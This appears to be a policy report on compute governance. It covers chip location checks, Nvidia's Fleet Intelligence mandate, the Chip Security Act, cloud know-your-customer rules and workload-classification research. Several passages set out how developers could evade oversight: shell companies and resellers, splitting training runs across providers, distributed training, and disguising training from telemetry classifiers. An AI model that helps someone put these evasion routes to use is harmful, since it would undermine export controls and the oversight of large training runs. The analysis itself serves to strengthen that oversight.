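Governments and chipmakers have so far moved fastest on the simpler problem of verifying where a chip is. The usual method relies on the time a message takes to travel. A computer at a known location, called the landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay.

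Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. A message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

$$\text{maximum distance in km} \approx 100 \times \text{round-trip delay in ms}$$

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets an answer from a chip after 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 kilometres, so it could be in Singapore, in Kuala Lumpur or on a nearby Indonesian island. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. More landmarks narrow the area, but where borders are close, the method may still not show which country the chip is in.

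Response delay can show that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. An answer that takes 50 milliseconds may come from a distant chip or from one next door on a slow connection, because cables take detours and network equipment adds waiting time. Someone who wants to hide a chip's location can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light does in the cable. The method therefore depends on the chip's key staying secret and on the landmark being trustworthy.

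None of this reveals who is using the chip. The chip's key stays the same for every tenant. If a data centre in Malaysia rents a cluster to a local university in the spring and to a foreign developer in the summer, the same chips respond from the same address with the same delay both times. The measurement doesn't include the remote user's connection to the data centre.

Location checks address a different problem, which is chips being moved to another country after they are shipped. The news site Lowyat.NET reports in *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* that Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. A working location check could have exposed the move if the chips had responded. If a chip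 stops responding, an inspector has a reason to visit its last known address.

### Nvidia's location requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neocloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the US export-control agency. A year earlier, Nvidia had described the software as a service that customers could choose to install, and had said that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology.

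Fleet Intelligence combines a small program on the server that holds the chips with an online service that receives the program's data. Nvidia tells software developers that it can also confirm cryptographically that a GPU is intact. According to PC Guide, it estimates a chip's location from the delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as one could guess a computer's location from its internet address. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* describes how the service compares response times with a table of expected values. The comparison uses security functions that Nvidia's chips have had since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so a provider does not need new chips.

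The software reports much besides location, including GPU utilisation, according to Converge Digest. That reading would help estimate the least certain term in the formula for training compute. But the readings describe machines, and the software works with any scheduler, without needing information about whose jobs are running. When Nvidia writes that "customers" can verify their products, it means the companies that bought the chips. An official looking for a developer would want to find those companies' own customers.

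Bare-metal rentals make monitoring even harder, because the tenant controls the software on the server where the agent runs. The provider would need the tenant's cooperation to keep the agent running, probably through a clause in the rental contract.

Coverage is small so far. Nvidia puts it at over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, while the older Colossus site alone has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The new requirement also leaves out American cloud companies, including those with data centres abroad. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed specific enforcement procedures or penalties, although it will continue its own checks at customers' sites after delivery.

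Nvidia treats user identity as a separate matter. Its announcement covers the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access under another heading.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed it in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement of 30 November supports the claim that the checks are feasible, at least for approximate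 location.

By November the Senate had put the Chip Security Act into its version of the annual defence act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the defence act, but Congress has done so every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act was likely to become law.

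The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require a signal from every chip, because the Commerce Department could choose among methods that include inspections, declarations by companies and location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that the bill provides for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, because a company that knows the date can move chips beforehand. Shavit's sampling formula also depends on randomness. A predictable date would be even easier to exploit in a rented data centre, since a tenant could end its contract before the inspectors arrived.

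The version Rehman quotes covers chips that go to a foreign country or change hands within one, so it would not apply to the sites in Indiana, Texas and Tennessee where Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have much of their capacity. It is also aimed at chips "illegally diverted to destinations of concern", and a chip in an approved data centre has not been diverted when a distant customer logs in. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. But a chipmaker has little reason to suspect this when the chips are where they should be and only the provider knows who is renting them. A separate proposal in Congress for that case, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority over chip rentals.

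## Customer identification by cloud companies: the 2023 proposal and the 2024 US draft rule

The records on a rented chip lead at best to an account at a cloud company, and tracing the user further depends on what the company knows about the account holder. Under long-standing know-your-customer (KYC) rules, banks must establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it, and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar rules for companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting advanced chips from them. About three months later, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required them to do so.

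### Egan and Heim's scheme

The scheme would apply to any compute provider with enough AI chips for a customer to exceed a set amount of training compute. At first it would cover a few large American cloud companies. Egan and Heim leave open whether it should also cover companies that train on their own chips, as Google does, and think including them would probably require a new presidential order.

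Heim and Egan first suggested a threshold at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, and in their comment to BIS in December 2023 they supported a threshold of 1e26 FLOP. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, which it already counts for billing, and convert them into operations. At 40% utilisation, 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. Heim and Egan recommend warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which a customer with 32,500 H100s would reach after 45 and 72 days. The count covers everything the customer does with the chips, so some heavy users who never train a large model would also reach the threshold.

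A customer approaching the threshold would have to prove that it was a registered company and name its directors, board members and beneficial owners, meaning the people who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it. The provider would record each owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number, and check the information against official registers. The provider would also ask in general terms what the computing was for, and look into any subletting.

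The provider would keep most customers' details to itself and report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. Possible warning signs include owners or directors with ties to a country of concern, large data flows to or from such a country, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing than the largest current models need.

The provider would have to cut off a customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks. Egan and Heim also want the government to be able to order a provider to pause or end a rental. They recommend changing the export rules so that providers would need a licence to supply above-threshold computing to anyone on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. They oppose a ban on all Chinese customers, which they expect would take business from American cloud companies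 and push China to build its own capacity.

Egan and Heim draw a lesson from American banks, which must report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Some customers began to split their money into smaller amounts to avoid the reports. A developer could likewise split a run into four stages of 3.1e25 FLOP at different providers, each at 31% of the threshold and too low even for the first warning. Egan and Heim propose that providers compare customers through private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that shows two companies which entries their lists have in common and nothing else. But four shell companies with different names would produce no match, so the providers would have to compare the owners instead. That works only if the customers have named the real owners.

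### Does renting leave a government more control than selling?

A foreign buyer of American chips can combine several small batches, each harmless on its own, into a large cluster. Heim and Egan prefer rentals to sales because the provider keeps the chips and can limit each customer's use or end access as soon as the government changes its policy.

If a cloud provider ends a developer's access on day 80 of a 90-day training run, the developer can keep the weights it has saved and finish the training elsewhere. To prevent a particular developer from training a model, the provider has to identify the developer before the run or early in it.

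The larger difficulty is that the provider, not the government, measures how much customers use the chips and can cut off their access. The US government controls a rental only as far as it can give the provider orders. It can do that when an American company rents out its own chips, but much less easily when a Malaysian company buys Nvidia chips and rents them to others. It then has roughly the influence it has over any other foreign buyer, which is to attach conditions to the sale or refuse the next shipment.

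This gap looked fairly small in 2023. Heim and Egan noted that American technology companies owned most of the world's large data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). Those figures cover all cloud computing, though, and a developer needs only one provider with a large enough cluster. Heim and Egan also warn that strict American rules could send customers to less regulated countries, and that American cloud companies might transfer ownership of their overseas data centres to foreign entities to escape the rules. They want the United States to agree on a common scheme with other countries that host many data centres, and to threaten to withhold chips if persuasion fails.

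So their argument holds for chips that remain American-owned. When a foreign provider owns the chips, the argument holds only if that provider's government requires similar checks or the provider agrees to them as a condition of purchase.

### The draft rule of January 2024

The draft grew out of two executive orders with different aims. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks in the SolarWinds attack. Foreign hackers often rented American servers briefly and moved on before investigators could identify them, so the order directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. According to Allison and Triolo, work on the rule stalled early in the Biden administration after industry objected. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 revived the work and extended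 it to cover foreign resellers and foreign customers who train large AI models.

The resulting draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covers far more than AI. Its definition of IaaS includes bare-metal servers, free trials and services that speed up the delivery of web pages. It would have applied to any "US person" that offered IaaS, including American resellers and the foreign branches of American companies. It left out their foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies under foreign law, so a Singapore subsidiary that owned its data centre and signed its own contracts would have had no duties under the draft. If it resold its parent's capacity, it would presumably have counted as a foreign reseller.

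The draft rule would have required every provider to have a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to obtain the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and source of payment, and the names of its beneficial owners. It would also have had to log the IP addresses the customer used to access the account, with dates and times. The draft let each provider choose how to verify identity, as long as the method led to a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. BIS chose not to require national identity numbers because it considered that unduly burdensome.

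Egan and Heim's checks would apply only to very large customers, but the draft US rule set no minimum size. Providers would have had to identify even a student in Lyon with a free trial account. They would have kept the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Each year they would have sent the Commerce Department a description of their identification programme, the number of accounts they had failed to verify and a list of their foreign resellers, but not a list of customers.

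The training reports are the part of the draft rule that comes closest to identifying a developer. A provider would have had 15 days to report any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in the training of a large model with potential uses in hacking. The report would have named the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, and given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of accelerator, and the measures to protect the weights from theft.

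The draft did not specify how large a model had to be. BIS planned to set the technical conditions in separate notices and update them as the technology changed. Executive Order 14110 had set an initial threshold of 1e26 FLOP. The duty would have applied once a provider had "knowledge" of such a transaction, which included being aware that one was highly probable or deliberately avoiding the facts. Providers normally cannot inspect a customer's work, but under this definition it would have been hard for a provider to claim ignorance after renting 30,000 linked chips to one customer for three months.

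BIS gave examples of who would have to report. If a provider trained a model for a foreign company on machines in somebody else's building, the provider would have to report, not the building's owner. An American company that invested in a foreign developer partly with cloud credits would have to report once it had reason to believe that the developer would use them to train a large model. The reports would have covered a French developer such as Mistral AI if it had trained a large enough model on an American cloud, but not OpenAI or Anthropic training their own models, because they are American.

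**Foreign resellers.** The draft rule would have let an American provider sell capacity to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification programme of the same standard. The reseller would have sent its training reports to the provider, which would have had to pass them to the department within 30 days of the transaction. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to correct faults in its programme, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. But the reseller would have kept the records on its customers. The department could have demanded the reseller's written programme from the provider, but that document describes how the reseller checks customers and does not name them.

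A provider with a good programme against abuse of its services could have asked the Secretary of Commerce to exempt it from the identification rules. The Secretary would have considered, among other things, how well the provider supervised its resellers and whether it cooperated with the police. An exempt provider would still have had to file the training reports, so it might have had to report a customer whose identity it had never formally verified.

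Under the draft rule, the Secretary of Commerce could have limited or banned accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in particular countries, in response to hacking through American cloud services. A training report alone would not have justified a restriction. The draft was inconsistent about timing. Restrictions take effect 30 days after publication according to its introduction, but the rule's text gives providers 180 days to comply, twice the length of a typical large training run.

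Companies that broke the rules would have faced civil or criminal penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. BIS expected criminal penalties mainly for intentional violations. Violations would have included failing to set up an identification programme, failing to file a report and giving the department false information.

### Objections and replies

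BIS had collected 21 comments on an early outline in 2021, and it summarised them in the draft. Most commenters worried about cost. BIS responded by letting each provider design its own programme and letting resellers adopt their provider's. It estimated that designing a programme would take 80 hours and cost $9,440, and that checking each new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. BIS was very unsure how many firms the rule would affect, with estimates ranging from 25 to 1,837. The higher number includes every telecommunications reseller in the country. Checking new accounts and updating programmes would have cost the industry between about $175,000 and $144 million a year.

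Heim and Egan also expect low costs, but for a different reason. They point out that very few AI developers will come near 1e26 FLOP, whereas banks must check every customer, which helps to explain why financial companies in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on compliance in 2022. This is a good defence of their own scheme and of the draft's training reports, but not of the draft's identification rules, which covered every foreign customer.

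Some commenters asked how the rule would fit with European data-protection law. BIS believed that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. Allison and Triolo describe a wider political problem with sending details of foreign companies' training runs to the US government. A group of French AI experts had already warned President Macron that the American plans threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". According to Allison and Triolo, US officials could answer that the rules would at first affect only a handful of foreign companies, and that most of the important AI developers in allied countries had already agreed to share such information voluntarily. This answer applies only to the training reports.

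Commenters also predicted that foreign customers would leave for foreign clouds. Heim and Egan think that laws on where data must stay and the need for nearby data centres would slow such a move, but not prevent it in the long run. Allison and Triolo add that the rule could strengthen Europeans who want to favour local cloud companies. They suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. American cloud companies would only confirm that a report had been made. This would answer much of the sovereignty objection, but it would make the developer's home government responsible for finding the developer, which is a weakness if that government doesn't want to look.

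Both executive orders relied on emergency powers, and Allison and Triolo also thought that using those powers broadly might provoke a challenge in court.

Some commenters in 2021 said the rule would fail because skilled hackers know how to get past identity checks. BIS's main safeguard was the requirement to identify beneficial owners. Egan and Heim accept that determined customers will still try to hide behind shell companies, and suggest spot checks by government investigators and rewards for whistleblowers. They consider this feasible because so few customers buy computing on this scale.

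### A shell company that buys through a reseller

Suppose a foreign developer wants to train a model with 1e26 FLOP anonymously. It sets up a company in Dubai, Larkfield, with a hired director and five hired shareholders who own 20% each. Larkfield rents 32,500 H100s for 90 days from a reseller in Singapore, which gets them from an American cloud company. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, this costs about $350 million. The table shows what each check in the draft rule would probably have found if the reseller had been honest and BIS had set the threshold at 1e26 FLOP.

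| Check | What it would find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The American provider identifies the reseller | The reseller's name, owners and payments; the number of chips and hours | Larkfield |
| The reseller identifies Larkfield | Its name, address, bank account and director | The developer behind it |
| The reseller asks who owns Larkfield | Five shareholders, all below the 25% limit | Private agreements to act for the developer |
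| The reseller logs internet addresses | Connections from Dubai | Engineers elsewhere who connect through a machine in Dubai |
| The reseller files a training report, which the provider forwards | A run of about 1e26 FLOP, its dates, and Larkfield's name | The developer's name |
| The Commerce Department asks further questions | Possibly the source of the $350 million | The developer, if the money passed through enough hands |

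The reseller could pass the ownership check without learning who controls Larkfield. Anyone with substantial control over Larkfield counts as a beneficial owner, whatever their share, so Larkfield should have named whoever directs it. But the reseller needs only a reasonable belief that it knows who the beneficial owners are, and the official registers would match what Larkfield told it.

The training report would be the most useful of these records. The department would learn from it that a company with no products and no history was spending $350 million on a training run, which is a good reason to investigate. But the report could arrive as late as 30 days after the deal, and answers to the department's questions could take another 15 days. If training began on the day of the deal, the run would be half finished by then.

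If the reseller was complicit, it could claim to be using the chips itself. The American provider would be the only honest party with any records, and it would know it had supplied a cluster large enough for a reportable run. Under the draft's definition of knowledge, it would probably have had to report the transaction, but the report would have named the reseller.

The developer could avoid the report by signing four smaller contracts, each below the threshold and each through a different shell company and reseller. The four resellers would still hold identification records, but under four names and possibly in four countries. American investigators would first need a reason to request the records, and then the help of the resellers or of foreign courts to get them.

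Using an American shell company might be easier still. If Larkfield were registered in Delaware and named only Americans as its owners, a provider that believed this after reasonable checks could have treated the account as domestic and checked no further. The provider would still have had to report training done on behalf of a foreign person, but only if it knew or should have known about that person.

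If Larkfield had rented from a Malaysian cloud company that owned its chips and data centre, none of the checks in the table would have applied.

### What became of the draft

The comment period ended on 29 April 2024. Allison and Triolo expected a final rule before the end of the year, but none seems to have been issued. On 20 January 2025, the Trump administration (2025) revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instructions for the training reports and for most of the duties on foreign resellers.

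Executive Order 13984, the basis for the identification rules, appears to still be in force. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) that continued the national emergency over foreign hacking in March 2026 still lists the order among the measures taken. The Commerce Department could probably still require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers under it, but would need new authority to require the training reports.

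It is unclear whether the department has formally withdrawn the draft. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in an automated index of government notices, shows no effective date and no matching final rule, though such an index can easily miss one. A proposed rule binds nobody until the agency makes it final, so cloud companies have most likely never had to comply with it. Customer checks returned in November 2026 as due diligence under the US rule on remote access to advanced chips.

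## What a compute provider can tell about a customer's work

The training reports in the 2024 draft rule would have depended on providers noticing when a customer trained a large model. Providers normally cannot see a customer's code, data or weights, so they would have had to infer this from other information. Heim and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can tell what type of job a customer is running and how much compute it uses, mostly from data they already hold. Experiments from 2026 support much of this for individual machines. Such data are far less useful when a developer divides its work among several providers.

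### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board certain people. They propose four roles for providers.

- Securing means protecting models and data from theft. Large providers already have guards, locks and firewalls, which are probably adequate against most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not against hackers who work for a state.
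- Record keeping means storing information about customers and their usage, so that investigators can later trace a harmful model to the people who made it.
- Verifying means checking who customers are and whether their work matches what they have declared.
- Enforcing means refusing, slowing or ending a customer's access.

Records can go unread until something goes wrong, but verification requires the provider to check them while the customer's work is under way. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. The provider would keep most of what it learned to itself, and would contact regulators only when it suspected a violation or they asked for information.

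A provider controls the machines, so it can block a customer's whole account without technical difficulty. It can't yet block a single model without affecting the customer's other work, because it can't see which model is running.

### The signals

This scheme divides AI work into four stages: design (experiments with different models and data), training, enhancement (refining a trained model) and deployment (inference). The table lists the main signals a provider can use to tell them apart.

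| Signal | What it helps to distinguish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and the network between them | Customers who could train a large model from those who could not | Serving a popular model can take as many chips |
| Hours of use | Small compute budgets from large ones | Does not show how the customer divided the budget |
| Power draw | Busy chips from idle ones, and possibly training from inference | Does not rise in proportion to the work |
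| Traffic between machines | One job on many chips from many separate jobs | The patterns change as training methods change |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Serving outside users from training, which needs little outside contact | An address may not reveal who is at the other end |
| Utilisation of each chip | Steady work from work that follows users' demand | The provider may be unable to read it on bare metal |

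Some combinations of signals are nearly conclusive, though no single signal is. If 10,000 linked chips draw steady power for three months, exchange a lot of data with one another and hardly contact the internet, the customer is almost certainly training a model. If power use follows the working day and short messages constantly go in and out, the customer is probably running a model for users.

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating the amount of compute. A provider can apply the formula for training compute or measure activity directly, for example by counting the instructions each chip carries out or the data that moves through its memory. Direct measurement would remove much of the threefold uncertainty that comes from guessing utilisation. Either way, the result is only an upper limit for any single training run.

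### From declaration to follow-up

The example process in *Governing Through the Cloud* has roughly five steps.

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. There are probably only a few.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration and records the signals.
3. It sets thresholds that separate the types of work. These can be simple rules or a classifier, a program that learns the differences from the recordings.
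4. It verifies the identity of any customer who wants one of the listed configurations and asks what the customer will use it for.
5. It compares this declaration with the classifier's result, and staff follow up the cases in which the classifier is unsure.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s and says it will use them to serve a chatbot, but the classifier detects long periods of steady work with almost no outside traffic. The customer might have an innocent explanation, such as using the model to process a large archive. The provider can ask for evidence, much as a bank asks about an unusual payment, and report the customer to the regulator if the evidence is unconvincing.

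The first step limits the work involved because it excludes almost all customers. It also gives customers an incentive to rent smaller clusters that are not on the list.

### How accurate is the classification?

When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the best evidence came from research computers. Classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which covers more than 3,000 jobs, could distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that classifiers would be as accurate in commercial data centres, because researchers had mostly run the jobs in the dataset themselves with standard software. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if an error meant reporting an innocent customer.

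In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari ran a more varied test, described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Once a second, they took nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It also worked on GPU models that were not in its training data.

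Even with that accuracy, most of the jobs the classifier flags can be false alarms if training is rare. The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. If a provider has 1,000 jobs and only ten are training, the classifier would flag those ten and about 30 others. The provider can reduce false alarms by checking only customers with very large clusters, or by requiring more certainty before it flags a job, though it would then miss more training.

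Rahman and Tajdari also tested disguised training. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round, and it learned to catch every disguise it had been trained on. In the hardest test, the disguises were new to the classifier and designed with knowledge of how an earlier version worked, and it caught between 43% and 87% of them. On machines with several GPUs, it caught at least 99.6% of disguised training, partly because chips that train a model together exchange data in recognisable patterns. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, but the largest machines in the test had eight GPUs, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

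One reason to expect training to be hard to hide is that it takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text, because the program must also work out how to change each weight. A provider can't check this ratio directly, since it doesn't know how much text a job has processed, so it has to look for patterns in the readings.

The readings must also be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the software beneath them. On a bare-metal rental, the customer controls that software too, so it could falsify the readings.

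A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

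Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four different ways. They trained a classifier on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each disguise. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but it caught the other only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the language model. Detection rose to at least 98% when they added a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when the program updates the weights. They designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so a new disguise might still get past it.

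Disguising a training run is also expensive. The four methods slowed training by between 28% and 69%. If the same penalties applied to a run of 1e26 FLOP, its cost would rise from about $350 million to between about $490 million and $1.1 billion. A developer that only wants to avoid a reporting duty might find it cheaper to report the run.

The same method might also help with step 5 of the process. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an H200 to check whether a chip is doing the work its user declared.

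Work is harder to classify from a single meter for a whole building. Training repeats the same steps, so its power use has a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site where one large training run shares the meter with several smaller ones, and compares it with a site where inference takes the large run's place. The smaller runs have rhythms in the same range as the large one, which makes the two sites harder to tell apart. A provider can avoid much of this difficulty by metering each customer's machines separately, but a power company cannot.

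### Reinforcement learning blurs the categories

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many attempts at a task. A program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference and can take up much of the computing.

Suppose a developer uses 7,500 of its 10,000 chips to generate attempts and 2,500 to update the weights. Even a perfect classifier, if applied to each chip separately, would label the 7,500 as inference, although all 10,000 are helping to train one model. Over 120 days the cluster could perform about 4.1e25 FLOP, but the classifier would attribute only about 1.0e25 to training. If the law counts the compute used to generate attempts as training compute, the provider's figure would be far too low.

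In reinforcement learning, the same chips can also alternate between generating attempts at a task and updating the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that each of their five-second training recordings contained at least one complete weight update. If a chip generated attempts for several minutes between updates, many five-second recordings would show no sign of training. Neither their experiment nor Rahman and Tajdari's has a category for reinforcement learning, so the accuracy figures from both may not apply to it.

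Signals from the whole cluster could help a provider distinguish training from serving users. Chips that generate attempts for a model to train on keep receiving new weights and send little to outside users, while a public chatbot has many users and rarely changes its weights. This difference shrinks when a model practises tasks that involve the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that training and inference may become too similar for regulators to rely on the distinction. Even then, a provider could report the total compute a customer used, without saying what it was for.

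### One developer, three providers

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s from each of three providers for the same 120 days and uses all of them to train one model. At 40% utilisation and with 16-bit arithmetic, each provider supplies

$$10{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 10{,}368{,}000 \approx 4.1 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

The total is about 1.2e26 FLOP, but no provider sees a run above 1e26. Without disguising anything, the developer can tell each provider that it is training a model, and all three classifiers will identify the work as training.

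One of several defences that Heim and colleagues discuss is to check how fast a customer computes as well as how much it computes in total. This would expose a customer that rented 32,500 H100s for 30 days from each of three providers in turn, because a cluster of that size could reach 1e26 FLOP in 90 days. It would miss a customer with 10,000 chips at each provider, unless the speed threshold was so low that it also caught many smaller developers.

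Heim and colleagues also argue that the threshold itself makes splitting difficult. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last one, so if the threshold is just above the largest existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each. They expected a developer to have trouble finding that many suitable providers. But a model just above the threshold needs only two or three, and a run of 5e26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would need six. Anthropic now has large contracts with at least seven companies that supply computing, so finding six no longer looks difficult for a rich developer.

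The remaining defence is for providers to combine their data. Heim and colleagues call for a secure way to do this but do not design one. A ledger of large rentals, run by either the government or the providers, would need at least the following:

- **Common customer identities.** The three contracts may be in three names, so the ledger depends on customer identity checks that reach the party in control.
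- **A low reporting limit.** If providers report only customers above 1e26 FLOP, the ledger will miss all three contracts. With a limit of 1e25, about $35 million worth of H100 time at $5 per hour, a developer would need more than ten contracts to stay hidden.
- **Comparable figures.** Each entry needs the type and number of chips, the dates, the hours and, if possible, the measured utilisation and number format.
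- **Frequent updates.** The example run passes 1e26 FLOP on day 98. A quarterly report on day 90 would show 9.2e25, and the next one would arrive two months after the run had ended.
- **Foreign providers.** If one of the three is abroad and does not report, the ledger shows only 8.2e25.

A government ledger would be simpler to run, but it would give officials a detailed picture of every large developer's computing. If the providers ran it, they would share customer information with competing providers, which could break antitrust law. Cryptographic methods can add up figures from several companies and reveal only whether the total exceeds a limit. These methods would keep individual contracts secret but could not correct a customer's false name.

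Even an accurate ledger would show only a customer's total compute, which may cover hundreds of separate jobs. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed 1e26 FLOP in less than two days, so the ledger would flag OpenAI constantly and reveal little about any particular model. The ledger would be most useful for unfamiliar customers. If an unknown company rented 30,000 H100s from three providers at once, an official would have good reason to ask what it was doing.

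For large developers, the ledger would have to be combined with classification. Rahman and Tajdari similarly argue that providers can detect split training runs only if each provider can recognise training on its own machines.

### Can distant clusters train one model?

A developer can train a model in stages at one provider after another without any special technique. The three clusters in the example, however, work at the same time, so they must keep their copies of the model consistent over long distances. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 also covers this possibility, with a test for "linked data centers".

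The weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B occupy about 0.81 terabytes. If each training step covers 16 million tokens, 10,000 H100s take about ten seconds per step. Sending a full set of weight changes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes about 65 seconds, so clusters that exchanged changes over such a link after every step would spend most of their time waiting.

A method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication) reduces the waiting. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the clusters combine their changes. With an exchange every 500 steps, the clusters in the example would work for about 82 minutes and then exchange data for roughly one minute. The method can make training somewhat less efficient because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

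Companies have already trained models across several sites. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models in several data centres in 2023, but it owned the chips and the network. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained a much smaller model on three continents, using about 6e22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 1e26 threshold.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulates a far more difficult case, in which a developer avoids regulation by using only clusters below the reporting threshold. Each site has at most 16 H100 equivalents and an ordinary home internet connection of 100 megabits per second, which would take 18 hours to send 0.81 terabytes. A well-funded developer could probably coordinate three large clusters with fast links now, since that is much easier than coordinating thousands of tiny ones.

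Over 120 days, each cluster in the example would send the others about 1.7 petabytes in some 2,100 regular bursts. Providers meter traffic in and out of a cluster, and Heim and colleagues note that its timing and volume can show that machines elsewhere are part of the same job. A provider that noticed the bursts would have good reason to ask where they were going. If the clusters instead worked one after another, the provider would see only one large transfer at the beginning and another at the end, much like any customer moving its files.

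### Confidential computing and trade secrets

Confidential computing protects data while a chip processes it. The program runs in a sealed part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator can't look into. Nvidia's H100 has one, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer some form of confidential computing.

This prevents a provider from examining the customer's model or training data, but the provider still knows how many chips the customer has and for how long, how much power the chips draw, and how much data they exchange. Most of the signals in the table would therefore still be available.

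The technique could even help with verification. Like the secure processor that Petrie and colleagues propose, the hardware can sign a statement about the work, for example that a customer ran a required safety test or did not use a certain dataset. Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fully validated such methods in commercial use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that hardware support would make it more certain that a report came from the chips in question.

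Customers have good reason to want this protection when the provider is also a competitor, as Google is for Anthropic. A rival may be able to guess when a new model is coming just from a record of chips and dates.

A detailed recording from an external probe is harder to falsify than the chip's own readings, but it could also expose the customer's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. One solution is to record less. Rahman and Tajdari consider their once-a-second readings safe for privacy because the readings give no access to weights or training data. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements. Another solution is a sealed device that analyses the signal on the spot and reports only the result.

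### Is compelled access an unconstitutional search?

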